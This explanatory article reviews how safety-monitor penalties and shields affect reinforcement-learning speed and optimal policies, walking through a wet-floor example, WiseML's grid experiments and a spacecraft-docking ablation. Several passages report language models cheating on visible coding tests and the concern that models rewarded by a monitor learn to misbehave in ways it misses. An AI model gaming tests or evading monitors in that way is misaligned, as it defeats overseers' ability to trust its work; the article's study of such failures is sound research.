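# Reward Shaping from Safety Monitors: Effects on Learning Speed and on the Optimal Policy

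## What does it mean to shape rewards with a safety monitor?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A safety monitor is a separate component that observes the agent during a run and reports whether a stated property holds, such as a robot staying off a wet floor. Shaping rewards with a safety monitor means using its reports to change the reward. When the monitor reports a violation, the training program subtracts a penalty. Researchers have done this with simulated robots, simulated spacecraft and, more recently, language models that write code. Some want safer behaviour and some want faster learning, and a penalty can achieve either one without the other.

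### States, actions, returns and policies

Training runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot in a room, its position), chooses an action (a move), lands in a new state and receives a single number called the reward. In many tasks nearly all rewards are zero. A negative reward acts as a penalty. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

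The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole episode, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish. That figure is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over randomness in the environment and in the policy. Optimality is defined relative to a reward function, so changing the rewards may change which policy is optimal.

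A robot has to cross a room. It earns 10 on the step that reaches the goal and nothing on any other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The shortcut takes three steps, from the start to a spot A, then onto a patch of wet floor, then to the goal. The reward is discounted twice, so the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The detour around the wet patch takes five steps, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. The optimal policy takes the shortcut because its return is higher, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the floor is wet.

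### The monitor and the property it checks

The term "monitor" comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", where a trace is the record of what the system has done so far. A monitor needs to observe only the agent's behavior, so it suits a neural network whose internals nobody can interpret. However, it checks only the individual runs that take place, so a thousand runs without a violation do not prove that the policy is safe. Model checking, a related technique, covers every run that a model of the system allows.

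Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a safety property as the requirement that "something bad should never happen". Formally, every run that violates the property reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. Some safety properties concern a single moment (the water in a tank never falls below one litre) and others a stretch of time (a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds). "Never enter the wet floor" concerns a single moment. If the robot takes the shortcut, it violates this property on the second step, and the monitor can report that immediately. But a robot that has stayed dry so far might still get wet on the next step, so in Leucker and Schallhart's scheme the monitor returns "inconclusive" rather than "true". Since a violation happens at a definite step, the penalty can go on exactly that step.

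### Reporting, changing the reward, blocking

The designer separately chooses what happens after the monitor reaches a verdict. In runtime verification, the monitor typically detects the violation and lets the program continue. In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues distinguish monitoring that collects data, monitoring that verifies properties and monitoring that enforces them, and remark that researchers usually use one name for all three. For a learning agent, it is more useful to distinguish between reporting the verdict, changing the reward and blocking the action.

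A monitor's verdicts can influence training without changing the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that uses a monitor's verdicts on a language model to decide which of the model's parameters to update, and keeps the verdicts out of the reward. The concern is that a model rewarded for clean verdicts may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

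Shaping adds a term F, based on the monitor's output, to the task reward R. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped reward as R + F. If the monitor passes or fails each step, F is a fixed penalty, −c, on steps with a violation and 0 on the rest. If the monitor gives a graded score, F varies with the score. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a language model that writes code receives R − λψ, where R is 1 if its program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score for cheating on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of that score. With λ = 2, a program that passes the tests but scores 0.6 for cheating receives −0.2, which is less than the 0 it would receive for failing the tests with a cheating score of 0.

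A blocking monitor, usually called a shield, controls which actions the agent can execute. It can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the first method, applying a yes-or-no mask to the actions at every training step so that the agent never executes a forbidden one. For the robot in the room, a mask at A removes the step onto the wet floor, which eliminates the shortcut. The detour is then the best route left, without any penalty.

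Shielding is harder than only reporting violations, because a shield must act before the harm occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a tank that holds 100 litres, with an inflow of up to 2 litres a second and a valve that must stay open for three seconds once it opens. A reporting monitor can detect the overflow when it happens, but a shield must forbid opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add six litres. Calculating this limit requires at least a rough model of how the tank behaves.

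*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) treats shields and reward shaping as the two popular ways of using a safety property in reinforcement learning, but a designer can use both. In WiseML, a system built by Mallozzi and colleagues, each monitor runs either in a shaping mode, which only changes the reward, or in an enforcing mode, which changes the reward and blocks the action.

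### A violation and a blocked attempt

When a monitor can block actions, "penalty" can mean two things. A violation penalty applies to a step where the agent broke the safety property, and an intervention penalty applies to a step where the monitor blocked an unsafe action the agent proposed. A shield that works perfectly prevents all violations, so an agent training behind it can receive only intervention penalties.

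*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) separates penalties for breaking a safety constraint from penalties for triggering the monitor. Run time assurance is an engineering term for a monitor that replaces unsafe control commands. Some agents in the study train without it and lose reward whenever they break a safety constraint. Others train with it and either lose reward whenever it intervenes or lose none. In the simulated spacecraft docking task, a successful docking earns a reward of 1. Each step with an intervention subtracts 0.001, while each step above the maximum speed subtracts 0.1 plus a further 0.1 for every metre per second of excess. Ignoring discounting, an agent would need interventions on all 1,000 steps of the longest possible episode to lose as much as a docking earns, but it would lose that much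 within ten steps of speeding.

Other work penalizes interventions far more heavily. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent receives a reward of −100 for each action the shield blocks, which lowers its estimate of the action's value even though it never executes the action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, uses the term "adaption penalty" for a penalty on actions that the safety layer had to change.

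Whether a blocked attempt should be penalized is debatable. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for a shield that replaces unsafe actions. The training program can penalize the action the agent proposed, or it can give that action the reward that the safe substitute earned. Under the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and its optimal policy may include them. This is harmless as long as the shield stays on. Penalties discourage unsafe proposals but do not guarantee that they stop, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training in both cases.

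### What the wet floor has to cost

Suppose now that the monitor in the room only changes the reward, subtracting a penalty c when the robot enters the wet floor. This happens on the robot's second step, so the penalty is discounted once and the shortcut is worth 8.1 − 0.9c. The detour is still worth 6.561. The two routes are equal at c = 1.71, and the detour is better for any larger penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the shortcut is worth 8.01, so a robot that learns perfectly will walk through the wet patch every time.

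The threshold of 1.71 is 10γ(1 − γ²), so it depends on the other numbers in the example. With a goal reward of 100 it would be 17.1. With γ at 0.99 it would drop to about 0.2, because an agent that barely discounts later rewards loses little by walking around. Whether a penalty is large enough therefore depends on how much the agent gains from the violation, and deriving general bounds on penalties requires estimating that gain for tasks where nobody can list the routes.

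*HACKTRACE* reports a result that looks similar. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the programs that passed the visible tests had cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, the share fell to 1–5%, but weak penalties did not suppress cheating. These figures don't establish a threshold at which the optimal policy changes, because they pool evaluations made every 20 steps over a 120-step training run and so describe policies at several stages of learning. Under a weak penalty, cheating might have remained the best policy, or another policy might have become best by too small a margin for such a short run to find it.

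### Best by which measure?

"The best policy" can mean at least three things here, and the room is small enough to show them all.

| Route | Task return | Enters the wet floor | Shaped return, c = 0.1 | Shaped return, c = 1.71 | Shaped return, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8.1 | yes | 8.01 | 6.561 | 3.6 |
| Detour | 6.561 | no | 6.561 | 6.561 | 6.561 |

The shortcut is optimal under the task reward. The detour is the best safe policy, meaning it has the highest task return among policies that never violate the property. Neither of these depends on the penalty c, but the optimal policy under the shaped reward does. A designer who adds a penalty for safety usually wants the shaped reward to make the best safe policy optimal, and in this room it does so once c exceeds 1.71.

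Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning more strictly, as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the safety specification both during and after training. A violation penalty alone cannot guarantee this, because the robot normally has to step on the wet floor at least once before it can learn from the penalty. Könighofer and colleagues write that reward shaping in general lowers the risk of violations after training, but that safety during training requires some restriction on what the agent may try. They report that early work on constrained reinforcement learning, a related approach that keeps the safety signal separate from the reward, also did not guarantee safety during training.

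A monitor also can't always guarantee that an agent will never do something unsafe. Even a careful robot sometimes slides on a slippery floor, so safety there has to be defined in terms of probability. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* builds shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 for a gridworld with a slippery cliff above lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the agent must stay.

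The choice of measure affects published numbers too. Bahrpeyma describes the standard convention in reward shaping, which is to train on R + F and evaluate on R alone. Hamilton and colleagues evaluate their docking agents on the full reward, including safety penalties, even agents trained without them. Both are reasonable, but returns reported under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

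### Learning speed is a different question

Bahrpeyma separates two questions about adding a term to the reward: whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one, and whether the shaped problem is easier to solve. There is a good deal of theory on the first question, including a proof that one family of added terms, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Much less theory addresses ease of learning, so the case for faster learning rests mostly on experiments.

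The penalty can change the robot's training without changing its best route, as it does with c = 0.1. Early in training the robot wanders, and it may step on the wet floor many times before it reaches the goal, so it learns about the penalty first. That could guide it usefully or just make it avoid the only short way across. With c = 5, the best route changes from three steps to five, so robots trained with and without the penalty are learning different routes. If the robot with the penalty settles down sooner, that doesn't show that the penalty speeds up learning of the original route.

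Training has converged, or "settled down", when further training no longer changes performance, and each study has to set its own test for this. Hamilton and colleagues rank their training set-ups by how well the trained agents perform with the monitor switched off, and use the number of training samples only to break ties.

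## What did WiseML, a monitoring system from 2019, do and find?

In 2019 Mallozzi and colleagues trained agents to cross small simulated rooms, half of them with a monitoring system called WiseML and half with no monitor. The agents with WiseML never drowned, converged more often and, by the team's count, converged up to 55% faster. The team credits reward shaping for the speed. But WiseML also blocked dangerous moves and carried out two steps of the task for the agent, and every monitored agent had all three forms of help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that WiseML as a whole helped, but it does little to show that the reward penalty contributed.

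### One training step

The idea first appeared in *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018), a short paper with no experiments. It proposed a monitor that would predict violations, forbid the actions leading to them and feed its verdicts into the reward, in "the role of a teacher for the learning algorithm". Its examples came from driving, and it raised delay as a concern. If a monitor takes too long to work out whether a car can clear a junction in two seconds, the light may already be red when the answer arrives.

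The 2019 version of WiseML sits between the agent and its environment, a grid of tiles where nothing moves while the monitor computes, so delay doesn't matter. The agent sees a window of 7 by 7 tiles. WiseML's perception component translates the same observations into facts that a rule can mention, such as "water ahead" or "light off". Suppose the agent stands in front of a water tile, with no door or light switch nearby, and proposes the action "move forward".

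Each rule has its own monitor and its own context, the condition under which the rule applies. A component called the meta-monitor then activates only the monitors whose context holds, which here is just the water monitor. That monitor checks the proposed action against its rule and detects that the action would break it.

In shaping mode, the monitor would let the agent step into the water. In enforcing mode, which the experiment used for every rule, WiseML blocks the move. It then substitutes an action the designer chose in advance or, if there is none, requires the agent to propose another action that breaks no rule. Several monitors may intervene on the same step, and the final action must satisfy all of them. The environment executes that action and returns a reward, from which the shaping component subtracts a penalty for the attempt. With the experiment's values, the agent would get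 −0.005 for the step and −0.1 for the attempt, or −0.105 if the two are added. Mallozzi and colleagues call the −0.1 a reward for "violations", but when the monitor has blocked the move, it is an intervention penalty.

The designer sets all of this in a configuration file with one entry per monitor, listing its name, pattern, context, property, mode and rewards. The file can set a reward for obeying a rule and a penalty for breaking it, but the values listed for the experiment include only the penalty. The learning algorithm needs no changes, so in principle any algorithm will work. The experiment used A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) with a form of neural network memory that lets the agent combine what it has seen over several steps.

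People write WiseML's rules by hand. Mallozzi and colleagues contrast this with Human Intervention RL, an earlier method in which a program learns from a human overseer which actions to block. A hand-written rule always blocks what it describes, though a learned blocker can recognise dangers that nobody wrote down.

### Four patterns and five rules

It is easy to make mistakes in temporal logic, the usual language for describing properties that unfold over time. WiseML therefore offers four templates, in which the designer fills in the conditions A and B. The templates come from a catalogue that Dwyer and colleagues began in the late 1990s after analysing 555 specifications from real projects. In the formulas below, □ means "at every step", ◇ means "now or at some later step", and ¬B W A means that B doesn't happen before A has.

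| Pattern | What it requires while the context holds | Formula | Rule in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | A never happens | □¬A | Near water, never step onto it |
| Universality | A is true at every step | □A | Near a light switch, the light is on |
| Precedence | B happens only after A | □(¬B W A) | In front of a door, don't go forward before the light has come on |
| Response | Whenever A happens, B follows | □(A → ◇B) | If the light is off, press the switch; if the door is closed, open it |

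The response pattern supplies two rules, for a total of five. Only the water rule concerns something that kills the agent directly. The monitor can check it very easily by looking just one tile ahead, because water tiles don't move and the agent can only enter the tile it faces. The shield for the water tank in the previous section, by contrast, had to allow for three seconds of inflow.

The response pattern requires the agent to respond eventually, so no monitor can prove a violation from a finite run. An agent that has ignored a closed door for a thousand steps might still open it on the next one. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such requirements liveness properties, in contrast to safety properties. WiseML avoids this problem by requiring an immediate response. When the agent detects a closed door in front of it, its next action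 must be "toggle", which opens doors and presses switches. If the agent proposes any other action, WiseML replaces it with "toggle". Mallozzi and colleagues justify this by noting that an immediate response is always possible in their grids.

The universality rule is odd. The light is off in the starting position that Mallozzi and colleagues show, so the rule, read literally, is already broken when the agent first detects the switch, whatever action it proposes. A penalty on that step couldn't teach the agent which action to choose, and could only make being at the switch slightly less rewarding. The rule for pressing the switch corrects this straight away, so the effect was probably small, but they don't discuss it.

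### The 3,000 runs

Each grid has two rooms separated by a wall, with a door in the wall and a light switch next to the door. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to pass through the door to reach the goal in the bottom-right. Water covers a quarter of the free tiles, and stepping on it ends the episode and sends the agent back to the start. While the light is off, the agent can't see the hazards in the other room. A program places the wall, door and water at random and checks that the goal can be reached.

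Mallozzi and colleagues generated 30 grids at each of five sizes. On every grid they trained ten agents with WiseML and ten without, each from scratch, for 3,000 runs in total. Both kinds of agent received +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for drowning and −0.005 for every step. Only the monitored agents could lose 0.1 for breaking a rule. A run ended when the agent converged or reached a step limit of 10,000 times the number of tiles in the grid.

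An agent counted as converged when, over several episodes in a row, it reached the goal, the number of steps it took had stabilised, its average total reward was positive and its "value loss" was under 0.01. Value loss measures the gap between the return the agent predicted from a state and its revised estimate after seeing the next reward.

| Grid | Step limit | Converged with WiseML (of 300 runs) | Converged without (of 300 runs) | WiseML faster by | Deaths per run without WiseML |
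|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 490,000 | 96.33% (289) | 78% (234) | 45.96% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 810,000 | 91.33% (274) | 47.67% (143) | 38.77% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 1,210,000 | 80.67% (242) | 33% (99) | 41.64% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 1,690,000 | 55.33% (166) | 9% (27) | 41.07% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 2,250,000 | 66% (198) | 2% (6) | 54.92% | 3,053 |

Over all sizes, 1,169 of the 1,500 monitored runs converged, against 509 of the 1,500 unmonitored ones. Chance can't explain that gap. The percentages for individual sizes are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that, because each size has only 30 layouts, with ten runs sharing each one. The monitored agents did better on the 15 × 15 grids than on the 13 × 13 ones, by more than ten percentage points. Larger grids should be harder, so either layouts that happened to be easier or the longer step limit must have outweighed the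 effect of size.

The monitored agents never died at any size, which confirms that the software works. This result was nearly guaranteed, since WiseML blocks every forward move into water and the simulated perception makes no errors. Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the result assumes perfect perception and correctly written rules.

On the smallest grid, the unmonitored agents drowned 4,484 times per run on average. Runs lasted at most 490,000 steps, so this is at least one drowning every 110 steps or so. Some agents kept drowning long after they had met the test for convergence. The death counts, like the speed-ups, cover only the runs that converged, so the lower figure at 15 × 15 is not evidence that large grids were less deadly.

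### Help with the task

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two agents also differed in several other ways. When the unmonitored agent walked into water, it lost 10 points and had to start over. When the monitored agent tried the same move, the monitor blocked it, and the agent lost 0.1 points and continued from where it stood. Blocking alone would let an agent explore much further in each episode early in training, when it moves more or less at random. If every new tile had an independent one-in-four chance of being water, an agent without blocking would get across ten new tiles alive only about 6% of the time.

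WiseML also did part of the agent's task for it. Mallozzi and colleagues write that their rules are "not related to the task that the agent has to achieve". This is arguable for the water rule but hard to accept for the door and switch rules, because the agent can't reach the goal without passing through the door, and the same paper describes turning on the light as an "implicit sub-goal". An unmonitored agent had to learn by trial and error that toggling opens a closed door. An agent that picks at random among the five available actions will toggle on one step in five, and may close the door again right afterwards. The monitored agent only had to end up in front of the door, and WiseML opened it.

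If the designer knows that doors need opening, there is no reason to make the agent rediscover it, and Mallozzi and colleagues present prior knowledge as one of the benefits of their method. But part of the speed-up may come from the agent having less to learn.

WiseML's two modes would have allowed a cleaner comparison. Running every monitor in shaping mode would have tested penalties without blocking, and running every monitor in enforcing mode with the penalty set to zero would have tested blocking without penalties. Mallozzi and colleagues did neither and enforced all five rules in every monitored run. They still write that the agent learns faster "thanks to the reward shaping feature", and Mallozzi (2018) gives the same explanation in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a thesis that includes an earlier version of the work. The explanation may be true, but it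 can't be confirmed from runs that combined penalties with blocking. Other researchers have since separated the two effects.

The group had run one earlier experiment in which a monitor issued rewards but blocked nothing. In *MoVEMo*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues used a driving simulator and described each goal, such as keeping to the middle of the road or holding 100 km/h, as a small state machine that gives out rewards. Before training, they used a model checker to confirm that the rewards made sense. For example, they checked that the speed reward is negative whenever the car is more than 10 km/h below the target speed on a straight. They then turned the state machines into a runtime monitor, which supplied the agent's entire reward.

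On an empty track, agents trained this way needed an average of 2.1 hours and 146 episodes to complete 20 laps, while agents trained with a benchmark reward from an existing program needed 3.4 hours and 303 episodes. With other cars on the track, the difference in time was smaller (12.0 hours against 13.1), and the monitor's agents spent more of their time stuck (37.2% against 29.7%). So rewards from a monitor can speed up learning without any blocking. However, this compares two complete reward functions that encourage different driving. The benchmark rewards driving forward as fast as possible, while the monitor rewards a steady 100 km/h and lower speeds in curves, which may just be an easier way to complete 20 laps. Neither of the group's experiments, then, isolates the effect of adding a penalty to a fixed task reward.

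### How much faster?

The 55% speed-up (54.92% before rounding) that Mallozzi and colleagues cite in their introduction is for the largest grids, where only six of the 300 unmonitored runs converged. They compared average training times grid by grid and had to leave out every grid where no unmonitored run converged, so the figure comes from six grids at most. The speed-up on the smallest grids, about 46%, is more reliable because it is based on 234 unmonitored runs.

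It also isn't clear what "faster" means, because Mallozzi and colleagues give no formula. It could mean that a monitored agent needed 55% fewer steps, or 45 for every 100 that an unmonitored agent took, or that it made 55% more progress per step, in which case it needed about 65.

Leaving out the failed runs probably makes WiseML look less effective than it was. On the largest grids, 294 unmonitored agents used all 2.25 million steps without converging, and the speed comparison excludes those steps. The remaining grids are presumably easier, so a monitor helps less on them. The share of runs that converged is therefore better evidence than the speed-up.

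Even that share depends on a test that may have been easier for the monitored agents to pass. An unmonitored agent that still drowns now and then gets a reward of −10 when it had expected to reach the goal, and its value loss jumps. A monitored agent never gets a reward below about −0.1, so the same threshold of 0.01 is easier for it to meet. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, a study of monitors that grade behaviour instead of passing or failing it, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) simply check that a moving average of the reward has stopped changing by more than a set tolerance. They also warn that an agent can settle on a poor policy. WiseML's test partly guards against this by requiring the agent to reach the goal, but a test based only on task performance, with the same threshold for both agents, would have been fairer.

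The choice of rewards may also have favoured the monitored agents. Mallozzi and colleagues tried several values and kept the ones with which "the agent converged better", but they don't say which agent they mean. If it was the monitored one, the unmonitored agents trained with rewards tuned for a different situation. The penalty of 10 for dying matters only to an agent that can die. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for drowning once equals the penalty for standing still for 2,000 steps, and an agent that learns this too early may stop exploring. The unmonitored agents might have done better with a smaller death penalty. Tuning the rewards separately for each kind of agent would have shown whether the choice of rewards affected the comparison.

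The runs provide little evidence about the agents' final policies. The layout never changes within a run, so an agent could in principle memorise a route and cross the second room in the dark, saving the few steps needed to reach the switch. The monitored agents couldn't do this because WiseML stopped them from entering before the light was on, so the best route may have differed slightly between the two groups. Mallozzi and colleagues don't report the length of the final routes. They also don't report any trial in which they removed WiseML from a trained agent, so it is unknown whether the penalty of 0.1 had taught the agents to avoid water or whether they still relied on WiseML to stop them. They intended WiseML to stay on after training, and left experiments on that stage for later.

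The experiment supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes, but still a useful one. In static grids full of deadly tiles, with perfect perception and rules that point toward the goal, one learning algorithm succeeded far more often when a monitor blocked its fatal moves, opened its doors and penalized it slightly for mistakes. This fits the observation in Könighofer and colleagues' 2022 survey that enforcing safety can improve performance if the safety rules and the task are aligned. They were almost completely aligned in WiseML's grids, since drowning is unsafe and also ends any chance of reaching the goal. They conflict in the previous section's wet-floor example, where the unsafe route is quicker.

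### After 2019

Nobody seems to have published a replication. Mallozzi and colleagues planned larger experiments with other algorithms and more complex environments, and Mallozzi's 2018 thesis lists a paper on self-adaptive safety monitors as work in progress. That paper isn't among the publications in Mallozzi's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. The newer work in that thesis is mostly about contracts, which are formal statements of what a component assumes and guarantees, and about using them to specify robot missions.

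The closest later parallel is a pair of demonstrations in a 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues. A simulated drone has to deliver a package on a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone that tries to collide with it. As in WiseML's grids, the agent earns a reward at the goal and loses a little on every step. The shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so there are no blocked attempts to penalise. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent converged "in a fraction of the time", though the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward. Learning can therefore speed up greatly without an intervention penalty, which makes the WiseML paper's explanation of its result seem less secure.

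Könighofer and colleagues' other demonstration has no second drone, but wind sometimes pushes the drone off course. They tried shields that allowed a collision risk of 5%, 3% or 0% over the next 20 steps. With the 5% or 3% shield, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. The 0% shield forced the agent to take a long detour around the buildings, and its final reward was lower.

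## Does the gain come from the penalty or from blocking unsafe actions?

Either can help, and which one helps more seems to depend on whether a violation ends the attempt. When it does, as with drowning in WiseML's grids, blocking alone appears to produce most of the gain in learning speed. A penalty has often helped more when the agent can break the rule and continue. A penalty is also much better than blocking at teaching the agent to keep obeying the rule once the monitor is removed.

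Few studies train agents with the penalty alone and with blocking alone. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents learn to control a machine while updating their commands as rarely as possible. When the researchers removed the safety monitor, the average gap between updates fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, which is a clear loss. But they removed the blocking and the penalty together, so the loss could come from either one. Hamilton and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate the two, training 880 agents.

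### Five ways to train a docking spacecraft

Each agent learned one of three tasks. The easiest is to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. In the other two, a small spacecraft has to dock with a larger structure, moving either in a plane (2D) or in three dimensions (3D). The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres away and docks by coming within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. If it arrives faster, it crashes and the episode ends.

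The main safety rule in docking is a speed limit that falls as the agent approaches. Under Hamilton and colleagues' formula, the limit is about 0.41 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. An agent that breaks the limit can keep flying. Obeying the limit also helps with the task, because the agent then arrives almost slowly enough to dock.

There were five training set-ups:

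- No monitor: the agent learns from the task reward alone.
- Penalty only: the agent loses at least 0.1 on every step above the speed limit, but nothing stops it from speeding.
- Blocking only: the monitor replaces unsafe commands with safe ones. The learning algorithm still records the command the agent proposed, together with the reward that followed.
- Blocking with penalty: as above, but the agent loses 0.001 whenever the monitor steps in.
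- Corrected action: the monitor replaces unsafe commands without a penalty, and the algorithm records the replacement as if the agent had chosen it.

Ten agents with different random seeds trained in each combination of task, set-up, monitor type and learning algorithm. The two algorithms were PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns only from actions its current policy has just taken, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which also reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy and favours trying varied actions. After training, each agent attempted the task 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

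The pendulum experiment does little to answer this question. It had no penalty-only set-up, and PPO agents scored about 988 out of a possible 1,000 with no monitor, with blocking only, and with both blocking and a penalty.

### Docking with the monitor off

These are the results for PPO in 2D docking, tested with the monitor off. The agents with blocking had trained with an explicit simplex monitor, which hands control to a backup controller at the last moment before the craft leaves a precomputed safe region.

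| Set-up | Share of episodes that end in docking | Violations per episode | Steps per episode | Evaluation return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.47 | 132 | 261 | −19.6 |
| Penalty only | 0.68 | 1.1 | 759 | 1.7 |
| Blocking only | 0.83 | 155 | 230 | −18.3 |
| Blocking with penalty | 0.89 | 1.2 | 703 | 2.1 |
| Corrected action | 0 | 18 | 18 | −22.7 |

The penalty almost eliminated speeding, with or without blocking during training. Blocking alone didn't reduce it at all. Agents trained with only blocking docked often, but once the monitor was off they broke the speed limit on about two steps in three. The penalty also made episodes about three times as long. Some of the extra length is unavoidable, because the other agents were saving time by speeding. So the penalised agents learned a different way of docking, which makes learning speed harder to compare.

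The return column is a poor guide to how well the agents did the task, and success is a fairer one, because the return includes the safety penalties for every set-up. A docking earns 1 point, while 155 speeding steps lose at least 15.5. The blocking-only agents therefore score far below the penalty-only agents, although they docked more often. Hamilton and colleagues rely partly on the return when they rank penalty only as the most effective set-up overall, and blocking with penalty as the best choice when training itself has to be safe.

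The team repeated the 2D experiment with three other types of monitor, and those results suggest that the penalty contributed more than blocking, although success in the table above suggests the opposite. With blocking only, success was 0.83 for the monitor in the table but between 0.19 and 0.34 for the other three. Agents in the first two set-ups (no monitor and penalty only) never meet a monitor in training, so when they are tested without one, their results should differ between the four experiments only by chance. They still differ a lot, with success ranging from 0.20 to 0.47 for no monitor (average 0.33) and from 0.68 to 0.93 for penalty only (average 0.76). The table happens to contain the best of the four results for no monitor and the worst for penalty only.

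The advantage of the penalty is clearer in 3D docking. When tested with the monitor off, agents trained with only the penalty succeeded in 79–89% of episodes, compared with at most 55% for agents trained with only blocking and 23–28% for agents trained with neither.

The monitor also didn't block every unsafe action in these runs. When the blocking-only agents in the table flew with the monitor on, their average return was −22.5. The monitor's 242 interventions per episode account for only 0.24 points of that, and a failed docking for 1 point. The rest must come from speeding penalties, so the monitor repeatedly let the craft exceed the speed limit. A stricter monitor might have given different results for the blocking set-ups.

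The PPO agents with a penalty learned at a similar rate whether or not the monitor also blocked their actions. Hamilton and colleagues found that blocking could reduce the amount of experience PPO needed, but blocking combined with a penalty reduced it much more. Agents with a penalty also varied less between seeds.

The corrected-action agents failed completely, breaking the speed limit on nearly all of their 18 steps. PPO assumes the recorded actions came from its own policy, but here many came from the monitor. SAC can learn from actions that another policy chose, and on the pendulum it did as well with corrected actions as without them. PPO's average return on the pendulum fell to 307 when the monitor was off.

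### Safe agents that never dock

With SAC, the penalty made the agents safer but hardly better at docking. In 2D docking with the same monitor type, again tested with the monitor off, the penalty cut violations from 375 per episode to 18, while success rose only from 0 to 0.5%. Episodes averaged 996 of a maximum 1,000 steps, so nearly all of these agents stayed under the speed limit for most of the episode and ran out of time. Blocking alone did not reduce violations, which averaged 398 per episode, and the success rate was 0.8%.

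On a plot of shaped reward, the penalised SAC agents appear to learn fast, and Hamilton and colleagues write that they quickly reached their best performance, but that it "did not result in success". The designers of the docking task chose the reward values with PPO in mind, which may partly explain SAC's poor results. A penalty that works for one algorithm can therefore fail with another on the same task.

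### Relying on the monitor

An agent trained with a safety monitor may never learn to perform well without it. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly when they switch the monitor off. The table gives success rates for PPO in 2D docking. An explicit monitor uses a safe region computed in advance, while an implicit one simulates the backup controller to check that the spacecraft could still recover. A simplex monitor switches to the backup controller at the last moment. A filter makes the smallest change to the agent's command that keeps the spacecraft safe.

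| Monitor type | Blocking only, monitor on | Blocking only, monitor off | With penalty, monitor on | With penalty, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Implicit simplex | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Explicit filter | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Implicit filter | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Success fell sharply for three of the four monitor types without a penalty, but much less with one. Not all agents became dependent on the monitor, and which ones did depended on the random seed. On the pendulum, PPO agents with blocking performed equally well with and without the monitor, unless they had trained on corrected actions.

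The success rates make the penalty look more effective than it was. The penalised agents in the last three rows could dock with the monitor off, but they still broke the speed limit about 150 times per episode. A plausible reason is that the penalty was too small. With the explicit filter on, these agents triggered about 199 interventions per episode, for a total penalty of 0.2, a fifth of the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work.

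*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern in two-player Snake, where a player loses if their snake runs into its rival or itself. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each move. During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one. Shielded agents that also lost 100 points for each blocked move did slightly better than those that didn't, at least with a permissive shield that blocked only moves with more than a 50% risk of a crash.

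That last improvement may not come from the penalty. The agents trained with blocking alone had a much stricter shield, with a limit of 1%, which kept them away from apples whenever there was a slight risk. The comparison therefore changes both the penalty and the strictness of the shield.

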